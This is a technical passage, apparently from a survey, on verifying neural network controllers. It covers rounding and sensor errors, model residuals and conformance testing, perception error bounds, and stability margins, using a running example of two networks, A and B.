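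The network then has to pass a stricter test, in which its own action must stay permitted after every error within the bound. For the plant in the running example, with an output error of at most d, this means |1.2x + u| ≤ 1 − d. At x = 1, the thresholds are the same as before. Network B's law gives u = −0.3 and passes for d up to 0.1, and network A's law gives u = −0.7 and passes for d up to 0.5.

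In the last step, a program called Daisy sets the number of bits for each variable so that the worst-case rounding error stays within the bound. The code uses fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits after the point and needs only integer operations.

A looser error bound can make the code faster. For the robot with a reverse gear, the authors tested the rule v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10), where p is the distance to the obstacle. At p = 0 it commands a speed of −0.5, so the robot backs away. They proved the rule safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured position and the speed. A 32-bit version took 68 clock cycles and had a worst-case rounding error of about 0.000005, far below the allowed 0.25. When Daisy used the full allowance, it needed at most 17 bits, and the code took 30 cycles.

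The existing envelope for adaptive cruise control, where one car follows another, was not robust because its last resort was full braking, which it assumed would be at exactly the maximum rate. Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at 20 m/s and can reduce that speed by 8 m/s every second. It needs 25 metres to match speeds, or 28.6 metres if an output error weakens the braking to 7 m/s every second. A car exactly 25 metres behind would therefore crash if an error weakened its braking even slightly. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope to allow for inexact braking, then verified the network for acceleration errors of up to 1.0.

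Another version of the cruise controller chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating by comparing three scores. Near a boundary between two choices, an arbitrarily small error can change the decision. The change is harmless if both actions are safe there. The safety proof for this controller covers errors of up to 0.01.

The last case is an aircraft system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The full set of networks for this system is unsafe even in exact arithmetic. The authors checked the two networks that earlier work had proved safe, which take over when the current advice is "do not climb" or "do not descend". Both passed with the original envelope, but only for a very small error bound, printed as 25⁻³ (0.000064) without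 a unit. Meeting that bound with a uniform format took 42 bits.

| Controller | Error bound | Verification, exact arithmetic | Verification with errors | Code generation | Latency (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 25⁻³ | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
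| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 25⁻³ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

Verification took at most about five times longer when it included the errors, and generating the code took much longer than verification with or without them. The latencies come from the compiler that translates the code into a chip design, so they exclude any delay in the sensors or actuators. At a clock rate of 100 MHz, 656 cycles take less than 7 microseconds.

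Giving each variable its own number of bits reduced the total number of bits in these networks by only 2% to 6% and left the latency almost unchanged. Even with an error bound as loose as 1.0, the continuous cruise controller needed 31 or 32 bits per variable, which suggests that Daisy's worst-case analysis is pessimistic for networks of this size.

### A bound of 0.05 for networks A and B

Suppose an engineer wants to show that ε is at most 0.05 for both networks on |x| ≤ 1. If a network has one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units, its output is made of straight pieces that meet only where a unit switches on or off. The law is a straight line, so the gap between the network's output and the law is also straight between these bends. The gap is therefore largest at one of the bends, of which there are at most 16, or at x = −1 or x = 1. The engineer can calculate it exactly at each of these points,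 using the weights as the chip stores them, because converting weights to fewer bits changes them.

With several state variables, there may be too many bends to list. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) finds the largest gap by solving an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for each unit, as Fabiani and Goulart do.

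A tanh network has no straight pieces, but the engineer can combine tests with a limit on its slope, much as Alsmeier and colleagues do with their training data. Suppose the network's output changes by at most 3 per unit change in x. The gap to B's law then changes by at most 3.3, and the gap to A's by at most 3.7. If the engineer tests 401 states spaced 0.005 apart, every state lies within 0.0025 of a tested one, so its gap is at most 0.01 larger than the gap at the nearest tested state. If the largest tested gap is 0.04, the gap is therefore at most 0.05 at every state, with just enough room for single-precision rounding. The number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables, and four variables at the same spacing would need 26 billion.

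For the ReLU network, rounding adds an error of at most γ₁₈·M, because each term is rounded at most 18 times. M is the sum, over the 16 units, of the size of the output weight times the combined size of the input weight and the bias. Suppose M = 10 and the largest exact gap is 0.045. In single precision, rounding adds at most about 0.00001, so the bound of 0.05 still holds. In half precision, rounding could add up to 0.089, which is more than the entire bound.

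The half-precision network may still be accurate enough. There are only 30,721 half-precision numbers between −1 and 1, so the engineer can run the deployed code on each one and record the largest gap. Rounding the measured state to half precision adds less than 0.0002. But with four state variables, this would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

Several things would invalidate the bound:

- Further training changes the weights, and so does pruning or converting them to another format.
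- A test of every input applies only to the code and chip that the engineer tested, because another chip may add the products in a different order and round differently. The γ₁₈ bound holds for any order.
- A slope limit estimated from samples may be too low, since the network can be steeper between them.
- If a sum exceeds the largest number that the format can store, which is 65,504 in half precision, the error is no longer a small fraction of the result. Murray's method rules this out layer by layer before it bounds the rounding.
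- Sensor error can take the network outside the range that the engineer checked. At x = 1, a reading of 1.02 is enough, so the check has to cover every possible measurement as well as every safe state.

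## Measuring how far the model is from the real system

Network B's law is safe if no disturbance exceeds 0.1. A proof about the model can't show that the plant's real disturbances stay within 0.1, so the engineer has to record what the plant does and compare the record with the model.

### Residuals

Suppose a log contains the state xₖ and the action uₖ at every step. For each transition, the undisturbed model predicts f(xₖ, uₖ) as the next state. The residual, which *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) defines in this way, is the amount by which the prediction misses:

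rₖ = xₖ₊₁ − f(xₖ, uₖ)

If the disturbance is added to the next state, the model reproduces the transition exactly when wₖ = rₖ. The largest residual is therefore the smallest bound on w that lets the model reproduce every recorded transition, which is the model's backward error on the log.

In the running example, f(x, u) = 1.2x + u. Suppose the plant's state was 0.9, the engineer applied an action of −0.8, and the next state was 0.48. The model predicts 1.08 − 0.8 = 0.28, so the residual is 0.2. Suppose also that no residual in the log is larger. Under network B's law, a disturbance of 0.2 can move the state from 1 to 1.1, which is outside the safe set. Under network A's law, the same disturbance starting from 1 gives a next state of at most 0.7.

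A residual combines everything the model leaves out. *Disturbance-adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations* (2025) calls the sum of model mismatch and outside disturbance the "total disturbance". The mismatch usually depends on the state. If the plant's true factor were 1.25 instead of 1.2, every residual would include the term 0.05x, which is at most 0.05 inside the safe set but larger outside it. The controllers in that paper may occasionally leave their permitted states, so the state limits did not give a fixed bound on the total disturbance, and the paper's simulations used a bound estimated from residuals instead.

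Computing residuals also requires measuring every state variable. If a camera measures a cart's position but not its speed, the engineer cannot compute f(xₖ, uₖ) and has to look instead for a whole run of the model that fits the readings.

### Plant, sensor or actuator

So far the readings were exact. Now let the sensor return yₖ = xₖ + vₖ, where the error vₖ is at most 0.1 in size. The engineer can compute the residual only from the readings:

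yₖ₊₁ − 1.2yₖ − uₖ = wₖ + vₖ₊₁ − 1.2vₖ

The two sensor errors can together change the residual by up to 0.1 + 0.12 = 0.22. A measured residual of 0.2 could therefore come from sensor error alone, or from a disturbance as large as 0.42 that the sensor errors partly cancelled.

An error in the actuator or in the model's coefficient could also explain the logged transition. The table gives the smallest error of each kind that explains it by itself. It also shows how far from zero an error of that size can move the state in one step under each control law, starting inside the safe set.

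| Explanation | Size needed | Network A's law | Network B's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside push | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Sensor errors of opposite sign | 0.091 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Actuator delivers too little | 25% of the action | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Plant's factor is 1.42, not 1.2 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

If the sensor was at fault, the true state was 0.991 when the sensor read 0.9 and 0.389 when it read 0.48. Sensor errors affect the loop only through the action, and network B's control law multiplies them by 0.3. If the actuator was at fault, it delivered −0.6 instead of −0.8.

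Network A's law is safe under all four explanations. Network B's law is safe if the sensor or the actuator caused the residual, and unsafe if an outside push or a wrong coefficient did. The engineer cannot identify the cause from this one transition and needs other evidence, such as sensor readings taken while the plant is standing still, or a direct measurement of the actuator's force.

Models of real systems have more quantities that could account for the error. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) modelled a car brake on a test bench. Their model has six uncertain quantities: two in the build-up of pressure, one in the drift of the friction coefficient, one in each of the two sensors, and one in the initial friction. When they fitted these separately to eight braking tests,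 the coefficient for how strongly the pressure responds to a command ranged from 2.2 to 4.1.

*Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses an optimiser to fit the model's parameters and several uncertainty sets together, choosing the combination that gives the smallest predicted sets. This is a reasonable convention, but it does not identify what causes the mismatch between the model and the real system. A model that attributes a weak actuator's error to the sensor may fit the log and still predict badly when a new controller commands larger actions.

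An engineer can also fix the size of the disturbance and leave the plant open. *Controller design for robust invariance from noisy data* (2020) assumes a disturbance bound and considers every linear plant that is consistent with the data. If the plant is x⁺ = ax + bu + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the logged transition permits every pair of coefficients with

|0.48 − 0.9a + 0.8b| ≤ 0.1.

These pairs form a strip in the plane. The pair a = 1.2, b = 1 lies outside it, so under this assumption, and with exact readings, the engineer's model is wrong. Further transitions shrink the strip, and the controller must keep every remaining plant safe. If the assumed bound is too small, eventually no plant fits the data, and if it is too large, the controller also has to handle plants that the correct bound would rule out.

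### Fitting whole runs

Neighbouring residuals share a reading, so a longer log can rule out explanations that fit a single transition. If the residuals alternate between 0.2 and −0.2, sensor errors that alternate between −0.091 and 0.091 explain all of them, however long the run. Sensor errors alone cannot explain a long series of residuals that are all +0.2, because each error would have to equal 0.2 plus 1.2 times the previous one, and the errors would soon exceed the limit of 0.1. Two such residuals in a row require a disturbance of at least 0.089, three require 0.125, and a long series requires almost 0.18.

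Control theorists call this kind of test model invalidation. Roy Smith and John Doyle gave it a standard form for robust control in 1992. The engineer sets bounds on the perturbation and the noise in advance, then checks whether any choice within those bounds makes the model reproduce the data. If none does, the data refute the model. A model with w and v both limited to 0.1 is consistent with two residuals of 0.2 in a row but not three. The test is called invalidation because a model that passes may still fail on the next experiment.

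Conformance testing starts from the same question but leaves the bounds open and looks for the smallest ones that work. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three requirements, each stricter than the last:

- Reachset conformance requires each measured output to lie in the set of outputs that the model can reach at that step.
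- Trace conformance requires a single run of the model to reproduce all the outputs of a measured run.
- Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the measured states as well.

Their pendulum example shows how the first two differ. The pendulum hangs at rest, and the only uncertainty is a jolt that shifts its angle by a or −a at the first step. The angle then stays the same at the second step. The model can reach either angle at each step, so a measured sequence "a, then −a" passes the reachset test, although no run of the model produces it.

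Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a proof that certain outputs are unreachable from the model to the real system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that this conformance is also necessary, and that an engineer can check it only for the recorded samples. Transferring a property that depends on the order of events, such as "the valve never opens twice in a row", requires trace conformance.

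To find the smallest sets, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff keep the model's equations fixed and give each source of uncertainty an unknown half-width. A linear program computes the half-widths with the smallest weighted sum for which every measured run can be reproduced by deviations within them. A source has a larger weight if it spreads the predicted outputs more. Because the program uses a linearised model, they then add a bound on the linearisation error to keep the result valid for the nonlinear model.

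Sometimes no half-widths are large enough to explain the measured data. If the pendulum model allows no disturbance in the angle, the new angle must equal the old angle plus the time step times the velocity. No torque error, however large, can explain a measured pair of states that breaks this rule. The first section described the same difficulty with rounding and matrices of rank 1.

The pendulum data came from a simulation in which the pendulum was 5% longer than the modelled one, and the uncertainty sets had to account for the difference. Models fitted for reachset conformance reproduced none of the unseen runs of the pendulum or of a simulated quadrotor. Models fitted for trace conformance reproduced 98% of the pendulum runs and 97% of the quadrotor runs, with uncertainty sets of almost the same size. Fitting for simulation conformance made the quadrotor's sets about 1.7 times as large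 per output dimension.

### Defects and shadows

When f is a simulator instead of a formula, part of the residual may come from the simulator's numerical error. *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE* (Corless, 2025) examines three ways to treat that error as a backward error.

The first method uses the defect, the residual of a differential equation. If z(t) is a smooth or piecewise smooth curve through the points computed for x′ = f(x), its defect is z′(t) − f(z(t)), and z exactly solves the equation with the defect added to the right-hand side. For example, Euler's method with steps of 0.1 approximates the solution of x′ = −x by a straight line during each step. During a step from zₙ, the size of the defect grows from zero to 0.1 times the size of zₙ. The computed run is therefore an exact run of a plant with a disturbance of up to 10% of the state at the start of each step.

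The second way is to look for a different equation that fits the points exactly. Euler's method multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, so its points lie on a solution of x′ = −1.054x. The remaining task, according to *Backward Error Analysis for Perturbation Methods* (2016), is to decide whether the modified problem is still a good model of the phenomenon. *Optimal Residuals and the Dahlquist Test Problem* (2018) applies the same standard as for uncertain data, requiring only that the defect be small compared with the physical effects that the model neglects.

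Shadowing, the third way, keeps the equation and changes the starting point. *Global Error Analysis and Inertial Manifold Reduction* (2015) contrasts it with ordinary forward error analysis, which requires the exact and approximate runs to start together. In the running example with no control, x⁺ = 1.2x, suppose a simulator makes an error of up to 0.01 at each step. After 20 steps, the simulated run can be 1.87 away from the exact run with the same start. But some exact run that starts at most 0.05 away stays within 0.05 of the simulated run throughout. A safety claim covers a whole set of starting states, so the engineer can allow for the moved start by widening that set by 0.05.

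Shadowing is not always available. No theorem guarantees that long simulations of chaotic systems give the right statistics, and Corless leaves open why they usually do. An engineer who estimates such a system's failure rate from long simulations therefore assumes without proof that their statistics are right.

### From a log to an upper bound

If the readings are exact, the largest residual in a log is a lower bound on the model error, because the plant produced a discrepancy of that size at least once and may produce a larger one under conditions outside the log. A safety proof requires an upper bound, so the engineer has to add an assumption about those conditions.

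One option is to assume the residual varies smoothly, as the tanh network's error does between tested states. Suppose it changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, and every state and action the loop can visit lies within 0.1 of a logged one. If the largest logged residual is 0.2, no residual can exceed 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25. Both assumptions need support from outside the log. *Data-driven synthesis of Robust Invariant Sets and Controllers* (2021) requires a similar distance, between the recorded transitions and all possible ones, and acknowledges that it is unknown. Smoothness also helps only with repeatable errors, so it doesn't account for a gust of wind at a state the plant has previously visited in calm air.

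Gaussian-process regression is a more refined use of smoothness. It learns the unknown dynamics from data and returns a prediction μ(x) with an uncertainty σ(x), which grows with distance from the data. Under suitable assumptions, the true function satisfies

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x)

with a chosen probability. Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems Via Gaussian Process Regression*, use a bound of this kind to divide the state space into cells and limit the probability of moving from each cell to each other one. A model checker then sorts the starting cells into those that certainly meet the specification, those that may meet it and those that cannot.

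β is hard to determine because it depends on a measure of how rough f is, on the noise, and on how informative the data are. Skovbekk and colleagues point out that many earlier papers approximated these constants ad hoc, which strictly speaking voids the guarantee, and they derive formal bounds instead. They still have to assume that f belongs to a class of smooth functions, which may not hold for a robot arm that hits an end stop or a joint that sticks and then slips.

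The other common assumption is exchangeability, which means that the logged runs and the next run are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Suppose the engineer records 99 runs and takes their largest residual as the bound. Each of the 100 runs, including the next one, is equally likely to contain the largest residual, so the next run stays within the bound with probability at least 99%. This argument doesn't require smoothness or a model of the noise.

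The 99% is an average over all the logs the engineer might have collected, so the bound from the actual log may hold for less than 99% of future runs. If the runs are independent, the engineer can be 99.4% confident that the bound holds for at least 95% of future runs, but only 63% confident that it holds for at least 99% of them. The engineer would need 4,603 recorded runs to be 99% confident that the bound holds for at least 99.9% of future runs.

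Each additional quantity that the engineer fits weakens the bound. With d unknown half-widths and n runs, Lützow and colleagues prove an expected coverage of at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

Their pendulum model has five half-widths. With 500 runs, it covers at least 95% of future runs with a confidence above 99.9999%, and raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. The brake study had only eight tests. It used six of them to fit its main model, which has at least six half-widths, so the expected coverage that the formula guarantees is at most 1/7, or about 14%. The model did enclose the other two tests. According to the study, a useful guarantee would take many more tests, with varied inputs, since all eight used the same pressure command.

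How the runs were sampled matters as much as how many there were. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also used measurements from a KUKA industrial robot, and their trace-conformant models covered 98% of unseen test cases. Each test case was a half-second window from a random point in one of 34 recorded trajectories, and the unseen cases came from the same 34. The 98% therefore applies to new windows from familiar movements, and coverage of an unfamiliar movement could be lower.

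Uncertainty estimates that come with a fitted model are often too small. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) explains that when the model's structure is wrong, its parameters vary more from one experiment to the next than the theory predicts. It recommends repeating the fit with different test inputs and comparing the actual spread of the parameters with the calculated one.

### Errors of learned perception

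A controller that works from camera images also has a sensor error, but no manufacturer can specify it because it depends on a neural network and on lighting, weather and whatever else is in view.

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) model how the image is formed instead of using statistics. They split a scene into objects, such as the two links of a swinging arm, and describe how each one moves in the image as the state changes. From a range of states they compute bounds on every pixel, then on the action, and then on the next state. The resulting worst-case bound covers every image the model can produce, but not images affected by something outside the model, such as a shadow or a dirty lens.

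*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) combines a statistical bound with a worst-case proof. In its main example, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from images. Lin, Pinto and Bansal measured the network's errors on test images, chose bounds that covered a given share of them, and then computed whether any sequence of errors within those bounds could push the aircraft off the runway.

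The controller was safe when the bounds covered up to 99.68% of the test errors, but unsafe when they covered 99.7%. In a set of 10,000 images, that is a difference of two images. Lin and colleagues also found other gains with which the controller was safe at 99.7%.

The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32% of errors, which fall outside the bounds. If the camera took ten images a second, a 20-second run would contain 200 images, and on average 0.64 of them would have an error this large. One such image may do little harm. For ordinary errors within the bounds, the proof is too conservative, because it allows for the worst one at every moment.

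Random testing would have been a poor substitute for the worst-case calculation. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover driving in the dark among obstacles, with 10,000 runs from each starting state and random perception errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe starting states that the worst-case calculation found, because random errors seldom push in the same harmful direction for long.

Perception contracts work in the reverse order, starting from how much perception error the rest of the system can tolerate. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues fit a linear function to the vision system's typical output in each region of the state space. Around it they place the largest set of outputs that keeps the closed loop safe when the set replaces the vision system. They then measure how often the real vision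 system's output lies in the set. In simulations of a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn, over 90% of outputs lay in the set in some regions, with a probability of at least 0.9. The share could be low in very safe states, such as the middle of the lane.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a network to take the vision system's estimate and return an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. On test data, the ellipsoid missed the true value less than 0.2% of the time. They also prove a bound on the failure rate, but it contains a term proportional to √(p/N), where p is the number of network parameters and N the number of training samples. With a factor of 12 in front and the other constants equal to 1, this term would fall below 1% only with more than 1.44 million samples per parameter, so the measured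 rate is the more useful evidence.

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of parameters in the network. It scores the network's error on each example in a separate calibration set and sets a threshold near the top of those scores. For a new image, it returns every state whose score would be below the threshold. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the returned set contains the true state with the chosen probability.

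Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply this to a small robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft. A shield permits an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the predicted set. They used 825 of 5,500 simulated images for calibration. At 99.5% coverage, the standard rule would set the threshold at the fourth-largest of the 825 scores, so a few difficult images would determine it. Higher coverage reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway, but it also enlarged the predicted sets, so the robot more often had no permitted action.

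The 99.5% also applies to one image at a time. Over 30 steps, the longest run in the study, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 15%.

### When the assumptions fail

An error bound calibrated on data from one controller may not hold for another. Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration data from a robot without a shield. The shielded robot chooses different actions, so it sees the taxiway from different positions, and its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration images. They suggest collecting new data with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would establish the safety guarantee they want. The same problem arises for networks A and B if the log comes from a cautious human operator who kept the state near zero.

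A change to the plant has a similar effect. After a new brake pad or a software update, Lützow and colleagues offer no statistical guarantee until there are enough new measurements. In the meantime, they advise enlarging the uncertainty sets by a margin based on engineering judgement. Smoothness can also fail, for instance when a worn joint begins to stick. Monitoring residuals during operation may reveal such changes, but only after they have begun.

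Moving from a simulator to hardware also changes the plant. The engineer can measure this gap by setting the simulator to each state in a hardware log, applying the logged action and recording the residual. Perception error likewise needs to be measured on real images. The taxiing, lane-keeping and corn-robot studies used rendered images, so their error rates apply only in simulation. Sun and colleagues collected their data on a real quadcopter, where most of the error arose because the camera and motion-capture system were not synchronised. A simulator with perfectly timed sensors would not have reproduced this error. The quadcopter landed on its pad with the learned ellipsoids but failed to land safely without them.

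*Staying on Spec* (2026) took a disturbance range from earlier experiments and tested it in 60 new maritime trials in waves. The control inputs came from the same distribution as in the original analysis, which removed one common source of mismatch, but disturbances still fell outside the range in two trials. If the trials were independent, the true rate of such trials could be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The vessel can still stay within its predicted set of states when a disturbance falls outside the range, because that set allows for the worst combination of disturbances over the whole run.

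## Measuring fragility and telling it apart from model error

The largest residual in the log was 0.2, but network B's control law tolerates a disturbance of only 0.1. Either the model is too inaccurate or the controller is too fragile. To tell which, an engineer has to measure the loop's tolerance in the same units as the residual, then check whether another controller could tolerate a larger disturbance.

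### The margin as the reciprocal of a condition number

Suppose that a loop with factor a, between 0 and 1, receives a push of size at most d at every step. The push does most harm if it always points away from zero. From x = 0.5, the state after n steps is then

xₙ = 0.5aⁿ + d(1 + a + … + aⁿ⁻¹) = aⁿ·0.5 + (1 − aⁿ)·d/(1 − a).

This is a weighted average of 0.5 and d/(1 − a), and the weight shifts towards d/(1 − a) as the run continues. The state therefore stays within 1 forever if d/(1 − a) is at most 1, and eventually exceeds 1 if d/(1 − a) is larger.

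The factor 1/(1 − a) is a condition number, the most that the loop can magnify a persistent push. It is 2 for network A's law and 10 for network B's. The safety margin is 1 − a, or 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. It is the reciprocal of the condition number because the edge of the safe set lies at distance 1 from zero. If the edge were at 2, both margins would double and the condition numbers would stay the same.

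Numerical analysts call a problem ill-posed when its condition number is infinite. For this loop that happens at a = 1, where errors accumulate without limit. B's law is 0.1 away from that point and A's is 0.5 away, so here too the distance is the reciprocal of the condition number. Demmel (1987) showed in *On condition numbers and the distance to the nearest ill-posed problem* that the shortest distance to an ill-posed problem is proportional to the reciprocal of the condition number, or at least bounded by it, for matrix inversion, eigenvalues, polynomial roots and pole assignment. Pole assignment is the task of choosing a linear controller that gives a loop the desired rates of decay.

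The distance to the nearest problem with an infinite condition number κ is roughly 1/κ because κ grows at a rate close to κ². If the norm of its gradient never exceeds Mκ², then 1/κ falls by at most M per unit of distance, so reaching zero takes a distance of at least 1/(Mκ). If the norm is always at least mκ², following the steepest direction brings 1/κ to zero within a distance of 1/(mκ). For the loop, κ = 1/(1 − a) and its derivative is 1/(1 − a)² = κ², so M and m both equal 1 and the distance is exactly 1/κ.

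A fragile loop's margin is therefore hard to know accurately. Nicholas Higham's *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020) notes that, for many problems, the condition number of the condition number is roughly the condition number itself. If the plant's factor is 1.25 instead of 1.2, a 4% error, B's loop factor rises to 0.95 and its margin halves to 0.05, while A's margin falls only from 0.5 to 0.45.

### Small gain and the structured singular value

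A disturbance can also come from an effect inside the loop that the model leaves out, such as a joint that bends. Suppose this effect returns a disturbance at most δ times as large as the signal that excites it, and the loop turns that disturbance back into the exciting signal, magnified at most γ times. Each trip around the loop then multiplies the signal by at most γδ. The small-gain theorem says that the signal dies out if γδ is less than 1. For B's law, γ is 10, so the loop stays stable with any missing effect whose δ is below 0.1.

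With several errors in different places, the engineer collects the amplification from every error to every signal in a matrix M, and its largest singular value takes the place of γ. The test is still sufficient, but Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, describe it as "far from necessary", because it also guards against errors that cannot occur. Take

M = [ 0  4 ; 0.01  0 ].

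The largest singular value is 4, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 0.25. The smallest error that destabilises this loop feeds the first signal into the second input, which cannot happen if the two errors belong to separate components, such as a motor and a pump. With separate errors δ₁ and δ₂, the loop reaches the edge of stability only if 0.04·δ₁δ₂ = 1, so at least one of them must have size 5 or more. The real margin is therefore 5, which is 20 times the small-gain bound.

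*The Complex Structured Singular Value* (Packard and Doyle, 1993) defines the structured singular value μ as the reciprocal of the size of the smallest destabilising error that has the permitted structure. In the example, μ is 0.2. In general, μ is at least the spectral radius of M (the size of its largest eigenvalue) and at most the largest singular value of M, but the gap between these bounds can be arbitrarily wide.

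Engineers narrow the gap between the small-gain margin and the margin given by μ by rescaling the signals, which amounts to changing their units. If the first component's signals are measured in units 20 times as large, the entries 4 and 0.01 both become 0.2, and so does the largest singular value. The small-gain margin therefore depends on the choice of units, much as a solver's δ does, while μ does not. Dahleh and colleagues report that the best choice of units gives μ exactly when there are up to three separate errors. With more, it gives an upper bound on μ, and so a lower bound on the margin.

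### Trapping a network's margin between two bounds

A loop that contains a neural network usually has no formula for its margin, but an engineer can bound the margin from above and below. A proof that the loop is safe under every disturbance up to d shows that the margin is at least d, and a single unsafe run with disturbances no larger than d shows that it is at most d. For B's law, the solver's proof at 0.09 gives a lower bound. A constant push of 0.11 gives an upper bound, because it drives the state out of the safe set in 18 steps when the state starts at 0.5. A test that stopped after 15 steps would have missed this failure.

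*Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) obtains lower bounds for a margin that aircraft engineers already use. A gain margin is how much every action can be strengthened or weakened without the loop becoming unstable, and a phase margin is how much lag the loop can withstand, expressed as an angle. US Federal Aviation Administration rules include such margins. A loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable when gain and phase change together by a tiny amount, so the paper uses the disk margin α, which covers simultaneous changes. Its requirement, α = 0.353, means that the loop must stay stable when the plant receives anything from 70% to 143% of the commanded action (about 3 decibels either way), or when the action lags by up to 20 degrees.

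The certificate describes each activation function only by inequalities. For example, the output of tanh lies between zero and the input. A semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that computers solve reliably, then searches for a Lyapunov function that works for every activation function satisfying the inequalities. Repeating the check with different values of α finds the largest margin it can certify. The true margin may be larger, because the certificate also covers activation functions that the network does not use. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses inequalities of this kind to describe saturation, time delay and unmodelled dynamics.

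Guaranteeing a margin lowered the reward. On a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, where the maximum reward was 4,000, networks trained without any margin scored about 3,000. A network with the certified margin scored about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin scored about 1,500. The certificate was for a simpler model with a rigid rod. It covers the flexible rod only if the bending amounts to a perturbation inside the disk, and that depends on the model error, which the margin does not measure.

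Meeting a stability margin requirement also doesn't guarantee safety. B's law has a disk margin of 0.4, above the required 0.353, but a steady push of 0.11 still moves the system out of the safe set, because a stable loop can settle outside that set.

Lower bounds also depend on the tool used to compute them. Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0, a verifier that follows sets of states forward in time, on a neural network steering a rover past one obstacle. NNV's region of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as theirs over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds. An engineer who used only NNV could easily mistake the tool's overestimate of the unsafe region for fragility of the control loop.

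Random testing errs the other way, and its results can look more settled than they are. Lin and colleagues' random simulations missed many unsafe starting states, yet the estimates stopped changing within the first tenth of the runs. The remaining runs increased confidence in those estimates while revealing little new.

### Lipschitz constants and Lyapunov exponents

If a full proof is impractical, the engineer can estimate the amplification. A Lipschitz constant L of the closed loop bounds the factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. If L is below 1, a push of size d moves the state by at most d/(1 − L), which gives a sound lower bound on the margin. Bounding the plant and the controller separately and adding the results can overestimate L, because it ignores the sign of the controller's action. For B's law, this method gives 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, which suggests that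 errors grow by half at every step. The true value is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, because the controller opposes the plant's growth.

The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ is the long-run average rate at which a tiny difference between two runs grows, so the difference grows or shrinks like e^(λt). For A's law, λ is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and for B's it is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11. If λ is positive but the runs stay in a bounded region, the loop is chaotic.

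Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured λ for controllers trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 on seven simulated tasks. They displaced the state by 0.0001 and followed the difference for 1,000 steps, rescaling it every ten steps to keep it small. On the two-legged walker and the running cheetah, all three algorithms produced chaotic loops. On the simpler tasks, with a point mass and a pole on a cart, λ was negative for SAC and TD3 and slightly positive for Dreamer V3. With no controller, λ was zero, so the chaos came from the controllers.

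Dreamer V3's exponent λ on the walking task was 0.16, so a small difference doubles about every four steps and grows ten-thousandfold in 57. The controller still earned 949 of a possible 1,000 points, although it would have practically no margin if amplification alone determined it. When it balanced the pole, two runs that started almost together soon separated, but both kept circling within a region of high reward, and the reward was not sensitive to the displacement. Safety depends on whether that region lies inside the safe set, and λ gives no information about the region's size or position.

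A high average reward doesn't rule out fragility. When SAC controlled the walker, changing the torso's initial angle by up to 0.0005 degrees caused large differences in the total reward, and the worst runs earned far less than the average.

Young and Pugeault then trained Dreamer V3 with an added penalty on the spread of predicted runs, which is meant to reduce λ. The last column of the table gives the effect on reward when they added random noise to the observations.

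| Task | Reward, before → after | λ, before → after | With noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 | better |
| Swing the pole up | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 | better |
| Walker, standing | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 | similar |
| Walker, walking | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 | better |
| Walker, running | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 | better |
| Cheetah, running | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 | similar |

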